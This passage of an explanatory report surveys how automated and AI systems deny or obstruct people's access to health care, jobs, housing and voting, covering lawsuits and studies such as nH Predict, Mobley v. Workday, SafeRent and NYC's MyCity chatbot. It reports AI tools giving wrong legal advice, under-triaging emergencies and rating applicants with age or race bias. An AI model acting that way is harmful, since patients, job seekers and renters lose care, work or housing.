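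In April CMS postponed two further services, one of them deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time for "operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions in later years. Sutton said in June 2026 that CMS was not considering changes to the list. If CMS did add urgent services, even an answer within 72 hours could come too late for some patients.

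### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Disputes over automated denials in private Medicare plans are older. UnitedHealth's nH Predict does not use a language model. It predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing her with similar past patients.

In November 2023 the family of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the estimates to cut off care that patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. According to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), the plaintiffs also allege that more than 90 percent of the claim denials that patients appealed were reversed.

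In September 2026, social media posts presented the case as new and described the tool as an AI with a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026) explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the case was not new. The error rate is also misleading, because it covers only denials that were appealed, and the complaint estimates that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980 denials. The error rate among those could be much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It could also be high, because very ill patients may be unable to appeal.

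The court has so far ruled only on procedure, not on whether nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care. In February 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed, and in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm. The documents could show how often staff departed from the model's estimate, a question that also arises with Australia's aged care tool (covered under human review).

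### AI in messages, triage and prescriptions

WISeR and nH Predict affect who pays for care. Other systems advise patients or renew their medicines, where wrongly approving a patient's request can be as dangerous as wrongly refusing it.

Many US hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician then edits and sends. In 2024 researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston had GPT-4, now long outdated, answer 100 messages from invented cancer patients. Doctors judged that about 7 percent of the drafts could cause severe harm if nobody edited them, and 0.6 percent could cause death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, so the harm would again have come through delay. The time savings are also uncertain. In another early trial, at the University of California San Diego, clinicians with access to AI drafts spent about a fifth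 longer reading messages and replied no faster.

The same problem arises in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but with no clinician between the AI and the patient. Early in 2026 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, after doctors had agreed on the right level of urgency. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 percent of its answers to emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes, for example, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, so real users would probably see a different error rate. OpenAI has since released newer models.

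Language models can also help reduce clinicians' errors. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that warned clinicians of possible mistakes during nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. But patients did not report significantly better recovery, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

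Utah has gone furthest in letting software act alone. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot excludes painkillers with a high risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. The main benefit is speed, since a patient who waits a week for a renewal may miss a week of blood pressure tablets.

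The company Doctronic reported that its AI chose the same treatment as clinicians in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. Those cases were new complaints, whereas the pilot covers repeat prescriptions. A renewal can look routine and still be wrong if the patient is overdue for a blood test or has started a drug that interacts with the one being renewed.

Under the pilot's terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone. Even if they found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. The doctors would also see only what was on file at the time, so a false report that a renewal was complete might come to light only when the patient ran out of tablets.

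## Jobs: rejection by the same model at many employers

A job seeker whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another. This is job seekers' main protection against a bad decision, and it depends on the next employer judging them independently. If both employers screen applications with the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Ten applications, one decision

Correlated rejection means that employers turn down the same applicants more often than they would if each decided independently. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular suitable applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer about the same applicant, the chance is 30 percent.

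Most job markets probably fall between the extremes of one shared model and fully independent decisions. If the ten employers used three models whose mistakes were unrelated, all ten would reject 2.7 percent of suitable applicants (0.3 cubed). Among 100,000 suitable people, 2,700 would get no offer, compared with 30,000 under a single model and probably nobody under independent decisions. Each employer's error rate is 30 percent in all three cases, so an employer that checked only its own results would see no difference.

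Correlated rejection differs from discrimination, which means treating a legally protected group, such as women or people over 40, worse than others. A single employer can discriminate alone. A model that misreads two-column CVs could lead every employer that uses it to reject the same people, whatever their age or race, and discrimination law would rarely help them. The two problems can combine when a widely used model marks down older applicants, who then face the same bias at every employer that uses it.

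### The theory and its critics

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled a market in which firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate on their list. Each firm can use its own human ranking or buy a more accurate algorithmic ranking that is identical for every buyer. They showed that firms can hire worse staff overall if they all buy the algorithmic ranking. When two firms share a list, the second to hire always finds its top candidate gone, whereas a firm with its own list often still gets its first choice. Each firm may still do better by buying the algorithmic ranking, whatever the other does.

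That model concerns the employers' losses. In 2022 Bommasani and others described the applicants' side of the problem, in which the same people get bad results from many decision-makers, and called it outcome homogenisation. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) adds that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. It also cites an argument by the philosophers Creel and Hellman that excluding the same people in this way is unfair even when overall accuracy is high.

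*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) looks at who ends up with a job rather than who passes a screen, and doubts that shared algorithms raise the risk of exclusion. A simple case makes this doubt plausible. If ten employers have one vacancy each and 100 people apply, 90 go without a job whether or not the employers share a model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes, for its own model of hiring, that the risk to overall welfare does not seem serious. But a shared model can determine whether the same 90 people are rejected again in the next round, which a measure of total welfare does not show.

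Even employers that share a model may not all get the same answer from it, because they write different prompts, set different criteria and hold different data. Researchers can find out how much this matters only by looking at real decisions.

### One vendor, 156 employers

The best evidence comes from a predictive system, not a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games measuring traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, and the model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The paper counts applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because employers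 rarely considered them further.

The employers' criteria therefore differed, but the rejections still overlapped. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 percent received no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4 percent received none. The models turned down 42 percent of applications on average. At that rate, independent decisions would have left roughly 3 percent of the first group and 0.02 percent of the second without a recommendation. This comparison is rough because some jobs were harder to get than others, but the researchers accounted for that in their own calculation and also found more overlap than chance would produce. One likely cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone throughout that period.

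The researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people don't apply to every job. If they kept to jobs that similar applicants had sought, they would need 25 applications to be 99.9 percent sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

These figures do not show how many rejections were wrong, because the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. Ten careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compare these figures with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and the rejections looked independent. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the economists had deliberately made the CVs about equally appealing, so the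 companies had little reason to reject the same ones.

The same records contain evidence of discrimination. US regulators scrutinize hiring more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which is well within the four-fifths threshold. When the researchers checked each job separately, about 11 percent of jobs fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those jobs received a quarter of applications from Black candidates. Most applicants did not state their race, so the count is incomplete.

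### Language models choosing between applicants

Employers are starting to use language models for the same task. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from ten companies choose which of two invented applicants to call for interview, across 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, without changing the qualifications. They repeated every comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the two applicants halfway through.

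The models mostly favoured Black, female and younger applicants, and the age gap was the most consistent. Callback rates for applicants aged 45 to 58 were 1 to 13 percentage points lower than for those aged 22 to 35, depending on the model.

In 17.3 percent of cases, at least nine of the ten models rejected the applicant more often than not. If each model's decision had been a coin toss, the figure would have been about 1 percent. It was 5.6 percent for the base versions of the same models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to be useful assistants. Most of the increase came from the assistant training making the models better at matching qualifications to the job, so much of the agreement may be correct. But bias made rejection by nearly all the models more common for older applicants, at 20.1 percent, than for younger ones, at 14.5 percent.

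Bone and colleagues used fairly small models and gave them all the same short profiles and instructions. Their experiment suggests that buying different models would give employers only limited protection, but they did not test what happens when employers also write different prompts.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models could therefore make fewer wrongful rejections but concentrate them on the same people.

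The direction of racial bias is less consistent than that of the age gap. In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified white men, and Black men lower ones. The differences amounted to roughly 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. An employer can't assume that a result for one model and task holds for the model and task it uses.

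Evidence on disability is older and more limited. In 2024 researchers at the University of Washington added a disability-related award, scholarship and similar items to a CV, which should have made it stronger. GPT-4 ranked the enhanced CV above the original in 15 of 60 trials. When given written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people, it ranked the enhanced CV higher in 37 of 60.

Models also tend to rate text written by a model more highly than text written by a person. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) compared human-written CV text with versions that language models wrote from the same content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Simple measures aimed at a model's ability to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than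 half. No law protects people who write their own CVs, so many employers could reject the same applicants because of this bias without breaking discrimination law. If one model came to dominate screening, these applicants would be at a disadvantage almost everywhere, and few would guess why.

### When an AI agent did the interviewing

The largest field experiment suggests the opposite. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test.

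Of the applicants the agent interviewed, 9.7 percent received a job offer, compared with 8.7 percent of those interviewed by a person. Applicants interviewed by the agent were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to still be employed there after a month. When the firm offered applicants a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. Applicants reported sex discrimination about half as often after an AI interview. The agent seems to have drawn out more of the information recruiters find useful, and more consistently.

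This is good evidence that an AI agent can collect information from applicants without putting them at a disadvantage, at least in entry-level jobs with high turnover. The experiment did not test screening, because the agent rejected nobody, and it could not detect correlated rejection, because it followed applicants to only one firm. An employer that wanted the benefit without the main risk could let an agent conduct interviews and leave the judgement to its own recruiters, as this firm did. The discussion of human review covers how well recruiters resist a model's biased recommendations.

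### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley brought the leading lawsuit over hiring software in February 2023, suing the software company Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

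In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that discrimination laws for employers do not cover a software vendor (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers have handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates or deciding who advances. "Agent" here means someone who legally acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the software takes no part in the judgement. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates, and the claim that it had intended to discriminate.

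A judge at this stage decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so Lin did not find that Workday's tools discriminate, or even that they work as Mobley says.

Workday also objected that its tools vary from employer to employer. Lin replied that the tools could still share a component that discriminates, and that rejections from over 100 jobs in many industries made this plausible. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let applicants aged 40 and over sue together, even though employers can switch off or ignore the AI features. One such feature compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low". The order is provisional, so Workday can later present evidence that its system does not work uniformly and ask the judge to split up the group. Workday says employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its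 software in the period at issue, but the case covers only those that its AI assessed.

In July 2025, Lin extended the group to applicants scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, the plaintiffs' lawyers announced in *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). That month, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

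In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, even if the applicant and the job are in another state. Another surviving claim alleges that the software detects signs of illness, such as gaps in a work history. Workday calls the claims false. In a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

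The case against Workday may be harder to prove than to bring. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes a May 2026 ruling in which a magistrate judge let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice. The judge also ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, though some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. Measuring correlated rejection requires following the same applicants from one employer to the next, and Bommasani and colleagues could do this only because pymetrics had agreed to share its records.

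### Dismissal by software

Software also manages people who already have work. It assigns shifts, records lateness, issues warnings and, in some companies, ends the job.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Fraud detection software, not a language model, had flagged their trips or their use of the app. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases before closing the accounts. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as automated decisions, which European data protection law restricts when they seriously affect someone.

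The court ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Unlike most rejected applicants, the drivers knew at once that they had lost their work and which company was responsible, but it still took them more than two years of litigation to win an order for an explanation.

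## Housing: false statements about rights and wrong tenant records

A renter who asks a landlord's chatbot whether the building takes housing vouchers, and reads that it doesn't, will probably look elsewhere. She has not applied, so the landlord has not rejected her. Unlike the Uber drivers, she has no decision to challenge or ask anyone to explain.

### Refusal without a decision

An unrecorded refusal is a statement or obstacle that makes a person give up before the landlord has decided anything about them, such as a false claim that no flat is available. Renters who never apply don't get the protections that US law gives to applicants who are formally refused. A landlord who turns someone down because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

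Unrecorded refusals also make a landlord's figures look better. Suppose 100 voucher holders contact a landlord, and a chatbot tells 90 of them that the building takes no vouchers. The other 10 reach staff and apply, and eight get a flat. The landlord's records show an 80 percent acceptance rate for applicants with vouchers, although only 8 percent of the voucher holders who contacted it got a flat.

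The Housing Choice Voucher programme, often called Section 8, helps more than two million American families rent from private landlords. A tenant typically pays 30 percent of household income, and the voucher covers the rest of the rent up to a limit. Families wait years for a voucher, then have only a few months to find a flat unless they get an extension. Someone who is wrongly told that they can't rent a few flats, and believes it, can therefore run out of time and lose the voucher.

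### Harbor Group's leasing assistant

Software companies sell landlords "AI leasing agents" that answer renters' questions and book viewings. Some run on language models, while others choose from prewritten replies.

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent a flat near Chicago from Harbor Group, which manages about 55,000 homes. The AI leasing agent on Harbor's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher. Open Communities, a local nonprofit, looked into about 100 Harbor properties, then sued Harbor and PERQ, which supplied the software. Its *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleges that "preprogrammed conversational artificial intelligence" detected voucher holders and told them of a blanket ban on vouchers. The group argued that the ban amounted to race discrimination because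 85 percent of voucher holders in the Chicago area are Black.

The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) describes the software as rejecting applications. According to the nonprofit, however, it turned people away before they could apply, so Harbor's records of rejected applicants would not have revealed the ban.

Law360 reports that a federal judge signed a consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) on 23 January 2024. Harbor agreed not to refuse applicants solely because they use vouchers, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply bots that unlawfully and automatically turn away voucher holders. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that the defendants admitted no wrongdoing and that any payment is confidential.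 If Harbor's two-year reporting period began when the judge signed the decree, it ended in January 2026.

The case shows how one prewritten reply can exclude people at many buildings without anyone rejecting an application. It is poor evidence about language models because, by the plaintiffs' account, the software made no mistake and delivered the policy somebody had programmed into it.

Software can also obstruct renters without giving them false information. An investigation by fair housing groups found that Tenant Turner's rule-based software let landlords stop voucher holders from booking their own viewings. The company replied that those renters could still contact the landlord directly. In July, National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) announced that the company had removed the filter and agreed to pay the groups $85,000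 without admitting liability.

### MyCity: wrong advice to landlords

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on a language model, told landlords that they could refuse tenants with vouchers, contrary to city law. It also got the minimum wage wrong and told shops they could refuse cash. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners, and reporters at The Markup and THE CITY exposed its errors in March 2024. Days later the city still had it online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but defended keeping it.

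The affected person in this case is not part of the conversation with the chatbot. If a landlord reads the wrong answer and tells callers that he doesn't take vouchers, the callers can't know that he got this from a city website. The reporters' tests prove that the chatbot gave the answer, but they can't show how many landlords acted on it.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided in January 2026 to scrap the chatbot. Building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. Officials told StateScoop that they had not yet set a date for taking it down, but VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* describes it as already gone.

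Such a chatbot would now be harder to keep accurate. City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026) reports that a New York court has held a requirement to accept Section 8 unconstitutional, and that landlords are challenging the city's law. The right answer about vouchers can also differ from one city to another, because federal law does not list source of income as a protected characteristic, as the legal article *Operational Agency* (2026) notes.

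### A correct answer that leaves something out

Suppose Ms Smith has a voucher that would cover the full $2,281 monthly rent of a flat in Washington, D.C. She asks the landlord's AI leasing agent whether there is a minimum income. It replies that applicants need to earn three times the rent, or $6,843 a month. She earns $1,400, so she thanks it and ends the chat.

The agent described the landlord's general rule correctly. But the city bars landlords from rejecting voucher holders because of their income level, so the landlord could not legally have used the rule to reject her. She chose not to apply, although no one had lied to her.

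If she had mentioned the voucher earlier in the chat, this would clearly be an unrecorded refusal. The agent would have ignored a fact that made its answer wrong for her, which is an error about whom it was talking to. If she had not mentioned it, the agent did not make that error, but the result is the same. A better test is therefore what an ordinary renter would conclude from the answer. A landlord can't expect an agent to list every exception, and a long list would also put some people off. But the landlord can require the agent to mention any exception that changes the answer from no to yes for a large group, and to send everyone the application link whatever they ask.

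Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, recommends something similar for questions about vouchers or disability. It advises against passing these renters to staff, the usual remedy for a difficult question, because they may then wait for a call while everyone else books a viewing immediately. The warning is fair, but a prompt reply from someone who knows the voucher rules would serve Ms Smith better than an instant wrong answer.

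Renters seldom complain when a language model leaves out a better flat, because they can't see what it left out. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, received the requirements of 150 invented New York renters, each with a list of 120 real listings. The models almost always respected the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commute. But for 39 percent of the flats they recommended, the same list contained a cheaper flat that was closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. The better flat typically cost $900 a month less.

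Some of those cheaper flats may have been smaller or shabbier, since the comparison ignored floor area and condition. The 39 percent also depends on how many suitable flats a list contains. Stronger evidence comes from Lo's lists of only suitable flats, where the cheapest appeared in 94 percent of answers when there were ten flats but in only 54 percent when there were eighty. A renter would see five acceptable addresses and no sign that the cheapest was missing.

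### How screening turns a record into a refusal

People who do apply usually face tenant screening. More than 90 percent of landlords require it, according to Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*. The process varies but commonly runs like this:

1. The applicant pays a fee and gives a name, a date of birth and often a Social Security number.
2. A screening company searches credit files and court records, and its software decides which records belong to the applicant.
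3. The company lists what it found, and may convert some of it into a score or a recommendation to accept or decline.
4. The landlord's criteria, such as a minimum score or no evictions, turn the report into an answer.
5. Leasing staff pass on the answer.

The wrong person's record enters at the second step. Eviction files often contain a name and an address but no birth date or Social Security number. If the software accepts a matching surname and a similar first name, it can attribute another Smith's eviction to Ms Smith. In 2018 the property software company RealPage paid $3 million to settle federal claims that its loose matching, which did not involve a language model, had linked applicants to other people's criminal records.

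Once an applicant has been matched to someone else's eviction record, every later step can work correctly and still produce the wrong result. The score reflects the eviction, the landlord applies its rule, and the staff member reads out the answer. An AI agent that summarised the report would probably make things worse if it wrote "one prior eviction" and left out the name and address that might have exposed the mix-up.

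Dismissed eviction cases cause a different problem, because the record belongs to the right person but the landlord misreads it. A lawsuit by the Equal Rights Center (2025), a civil rights group, against the Washington landlord Jefferson Apartment Group cites research for the city's council. The research found that courts dismiss more than two thirds of eviction cases, and that about 19 in 20 tenants facing eviction are never formally evicted. At that rate, a screening rule that rejects anyone with a case on file would reject 19 people who were never formally evicted for each one who was. Some of the 19 may have paid late or moved out under pressure, but the rule treats them the same as someone whose landlord sued by mistake.

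Since 2022, Washington has barred landlords from asking about cases that did not end in a judgment for the landlord. The lawsuit alleges that Jefferson's buildings asked anyway. When one of the group's testers phoned in July 2024, a leasing agent said that the screening company decides, that it rejects people who "had a file against them", and that the building does not "personally assess anything". An applicant who wanted to explain would have to approach the screening company. These are allegations, and the complaint does not say that the screening software uses AI.

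A screening company generally has 30 days to investigate a disputed record, and by then someone else has moved into the flat. The correction may also not reach other companies, which keep their own copies of the court file. When many landlords buy reports from the same supplier, the same error can lead several of them to reject the applicant, as happens in hiring, and the applicant pays a new fee each time.

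### SafeRent: a score that ignored the voucher

Scoring can go wrong even when a tenant's records are accurate. SafeRent's score came from a predictive system, not a language model. Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts with a voucher, a reference from her landlord of 17 years and a cosigner with good credit. Her SafeRent score was too low, so the flat's landlord turned her down, and she had to take a more expensive flat.

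Her lawyers at Cohen Milstein argued that the score relied on credit history and left out the voucher, although vouchers pay on average more than 73 percent of the rent directly to the landlord. On a flat at $1,500 a month, the tenant would owe about $405. Her old debts may help predict whether she will pay that share, but they have very little bearing on the $1,095 covered by the voucher. Landlords could not adjust the score to reflect this. Because Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to have vouchers and low credit scores, the lawsuit alleged discrimination by race as well as by income.

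SafeRent replied that it only scored applicants and landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 the judge let most of the case proceed, accepting that a screening company can be held responsible for its part in a refusal. The parties then settled for $2.275 million, and the judge gave final approval on 20 November 2024. For five years, landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

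SafeRent admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful, and no court decided whether they discriminated. Multifamily Dive goes too far in saying the settlement "established" that both vendors and landlords face liability, since a settlement binds only those who sign it. The settlement also didn't correct the records used to produce the scores, so a landlord can still see another person's eviction in a voucher holder's report and refuse her because of it.

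### Tests of unequal treatment

Researchers have tested how language models rate renters and recommend places to live, but there is little evidence on how AI leasing agents treat the people who contact them.

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applications for a $1,500 flat from 0 to 100. Every applicant had the same income, credit score and references, and only the stated race, sex, age, citizenship and education varied. Across 5,760 ratings, Black applicants scored 1.6 points higher than white ones, and all 18 models favoured Black applicants. Women scored 0.7 points higher than men, and graduates 1.2 higher than non-graduates. White men without degrees averaged 86.6, about 3.6 points below Black women with degrees.

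Gaps this small could decide who gets the flat when several similar people apply, though they would not matter to a landlord who accepts anyone who scores above 70. The test also stated each applicant's race, which real applications rarely do, and left out vouchers and eviction records, even though the documented harm involves them.

Lo also varied the renter's identity while keeping the request and the listings the same. Of 48 comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the exception, mentioning a voucher slightly improved Claude's recommendations, by about $28 a month.

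In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) did find unequal treatment. Across 20,160 requests, they asked seven models, all now outdated, to recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in four cities. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black families mainly to Black, often poorer areas on the South Side, and directed other families with the same preferences north. The pattern varied by city and sometimes reversed in Houston.

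These results may be compatible. Lo's models ranked a fixed list against precise limits, while the models in the Chicago test had to choose from a whole city and interpret wishes such as safety and community. In that test, too, requests about budget and commuting distance mostly produced no steering outside Houston. The models also differed in age, so improvement over time could explain part of the difference.

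Most tests of AI agents that make decisions have so far not covered housing. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers hiring, lending and medical triage. One simple experiment still missing would send AI leasing agents pairs of messages that differ only in whether they mention a housing voucher, and compare the replies. Fair housing groups already test human staff this way. *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints* (Han, 2026) reports that testers who had phoned offices of Greystar, the largest US apartment landlord, since October 2025 gathered material for 114 complaints of voucher discrimination.

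### The landlords' case for automation

The Greystar complaints also support the landlords' best argument, that human leasing staff treat people unequally too. In 2020 researchers sent 25,428 invented enquiries to 8,476 rental listings across the United States, according to J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*. Inman's *Landlords more likely to respond to renters with white-sounding names* (2021) reports that property managers answered 60 percent of enquiries with white-sounding names, 57.2 percent with Hispanic names and 54.4 percent with Black names. Software that answered every message would close that gap in replies, though not necessarily any gap in their content.

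It would also answer faster. Multi-Housing News' *AI—and Renter Choice—Are Reshaping the Leasing Agent’s Job* reports that one landlord's assistant, Quinn, handled 242,115 leasing messages in 2025, or about 660 a day. An immediate answer at midnight is valuable to a renter with a few weeks left on a voucher, if the answer is right. EliseAI's *Renters Who Use AI Assist Are 43% More Likely to Apply* suggests that such tools encourage applications, but the figure comes from a vendor, and renters who ask questions about a flat were probably more interested in it to begin with.

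Uniform answers are a weaker argument for using AI agents. Harbor's prewritten reply was uniform, and it shut out every voucher holder who received it. But *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that a language model can answer two applicants differently.

Wrong answers are easier to trace and correct in a written chat log than after a phone call, when a landlord may not know who called or what the staff member said. With a log, the landlord can search for every conversation that mentioned a voucher, find the wrong answers and write to the people who received them. The landlord can also compare how often different groups of renters apply after chatting with the agent. If 40 percent of all renters apply but only 10 percent of those who mention a voucher do, the landlord has reason to read those conversations. The gap may have an innocent explanation,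 such as rents above the voucher's limit.

However, the log usually belongs to the landlord or its supplier and can be used against them in court, so they have a reason not to examine it closely. Ms Smith has no reason to ask for it, because she left believing that she earned too little.

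## Legal status: errors the affected person must disprove

A renter who gets a wrong answer from a leasing agent may never learn it was wrong. When a government doubts someone's citizenship or asylum claim, it usually sends them a letter, but they often have to prove the mistake themselves.

The burden of correction is the work of discovering an error, producing evidence against it and acting before a deadline. It is separate from the legal burden of proof, which asylum seekers already carry. For example, a woman who has given good evidence of persecution may also have to show that the asylum office's file misstates what she told the interviewer.

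Immigrants may lack what they need to find and disprove an error. They have to see the file to discover it, and disproving it may require a document from the police or a hospital in the country they fled. They also have to understand an official letter in a foreign language and answer it quickly. A refused asylum seeker in the UK, for example, usually has 14 days to appeal. US immigration courts do not appoint lawyers for people who can't afford one. Eagly and Shafer (2015) studied 1.2 million US deportation cases from 2007 to 2012 and found that 37 percent of people had a lawyer, but only 14 percent of those in detention did. Asking a US federal court to review a deportation order does not automatically stop the deportation, so some people have to continue their case from abroad.

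### Citizens flagged as foreigners

The US government launched Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) in 1987 to help agencies check whether immigrants qualified for benefits (Campaign Legal Center, *What Is the SAVE System?*). SAVE is a rule-based system that matches records, not a language model. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked it to Social Security records and invited states to upload their entire voter rolls. A DHS official boasted that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026).

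SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in Social Security records. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their records often stay out of date. If the record lists the voter as a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases. But some of its most accurate citizenship records can be searched only with an immigration number, which states do not collect from voters and DHS cannot always find. The resulting errors are systematic and fall mainly on naturalised citizens.

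In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters, more than half of whom turned out to be citizens. One had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from the county clerk's staff, whose initials were on the form. Missouri had told clerks to suspend flagged voters' right to vote before anyone checked the results. On its lawyer's advice, the election board in the city of St. Louis did not suspend them. In St. Louis County, a separate jurisdiction, a revision in January 2026 cut the list of flagged voters from 691 to 133.

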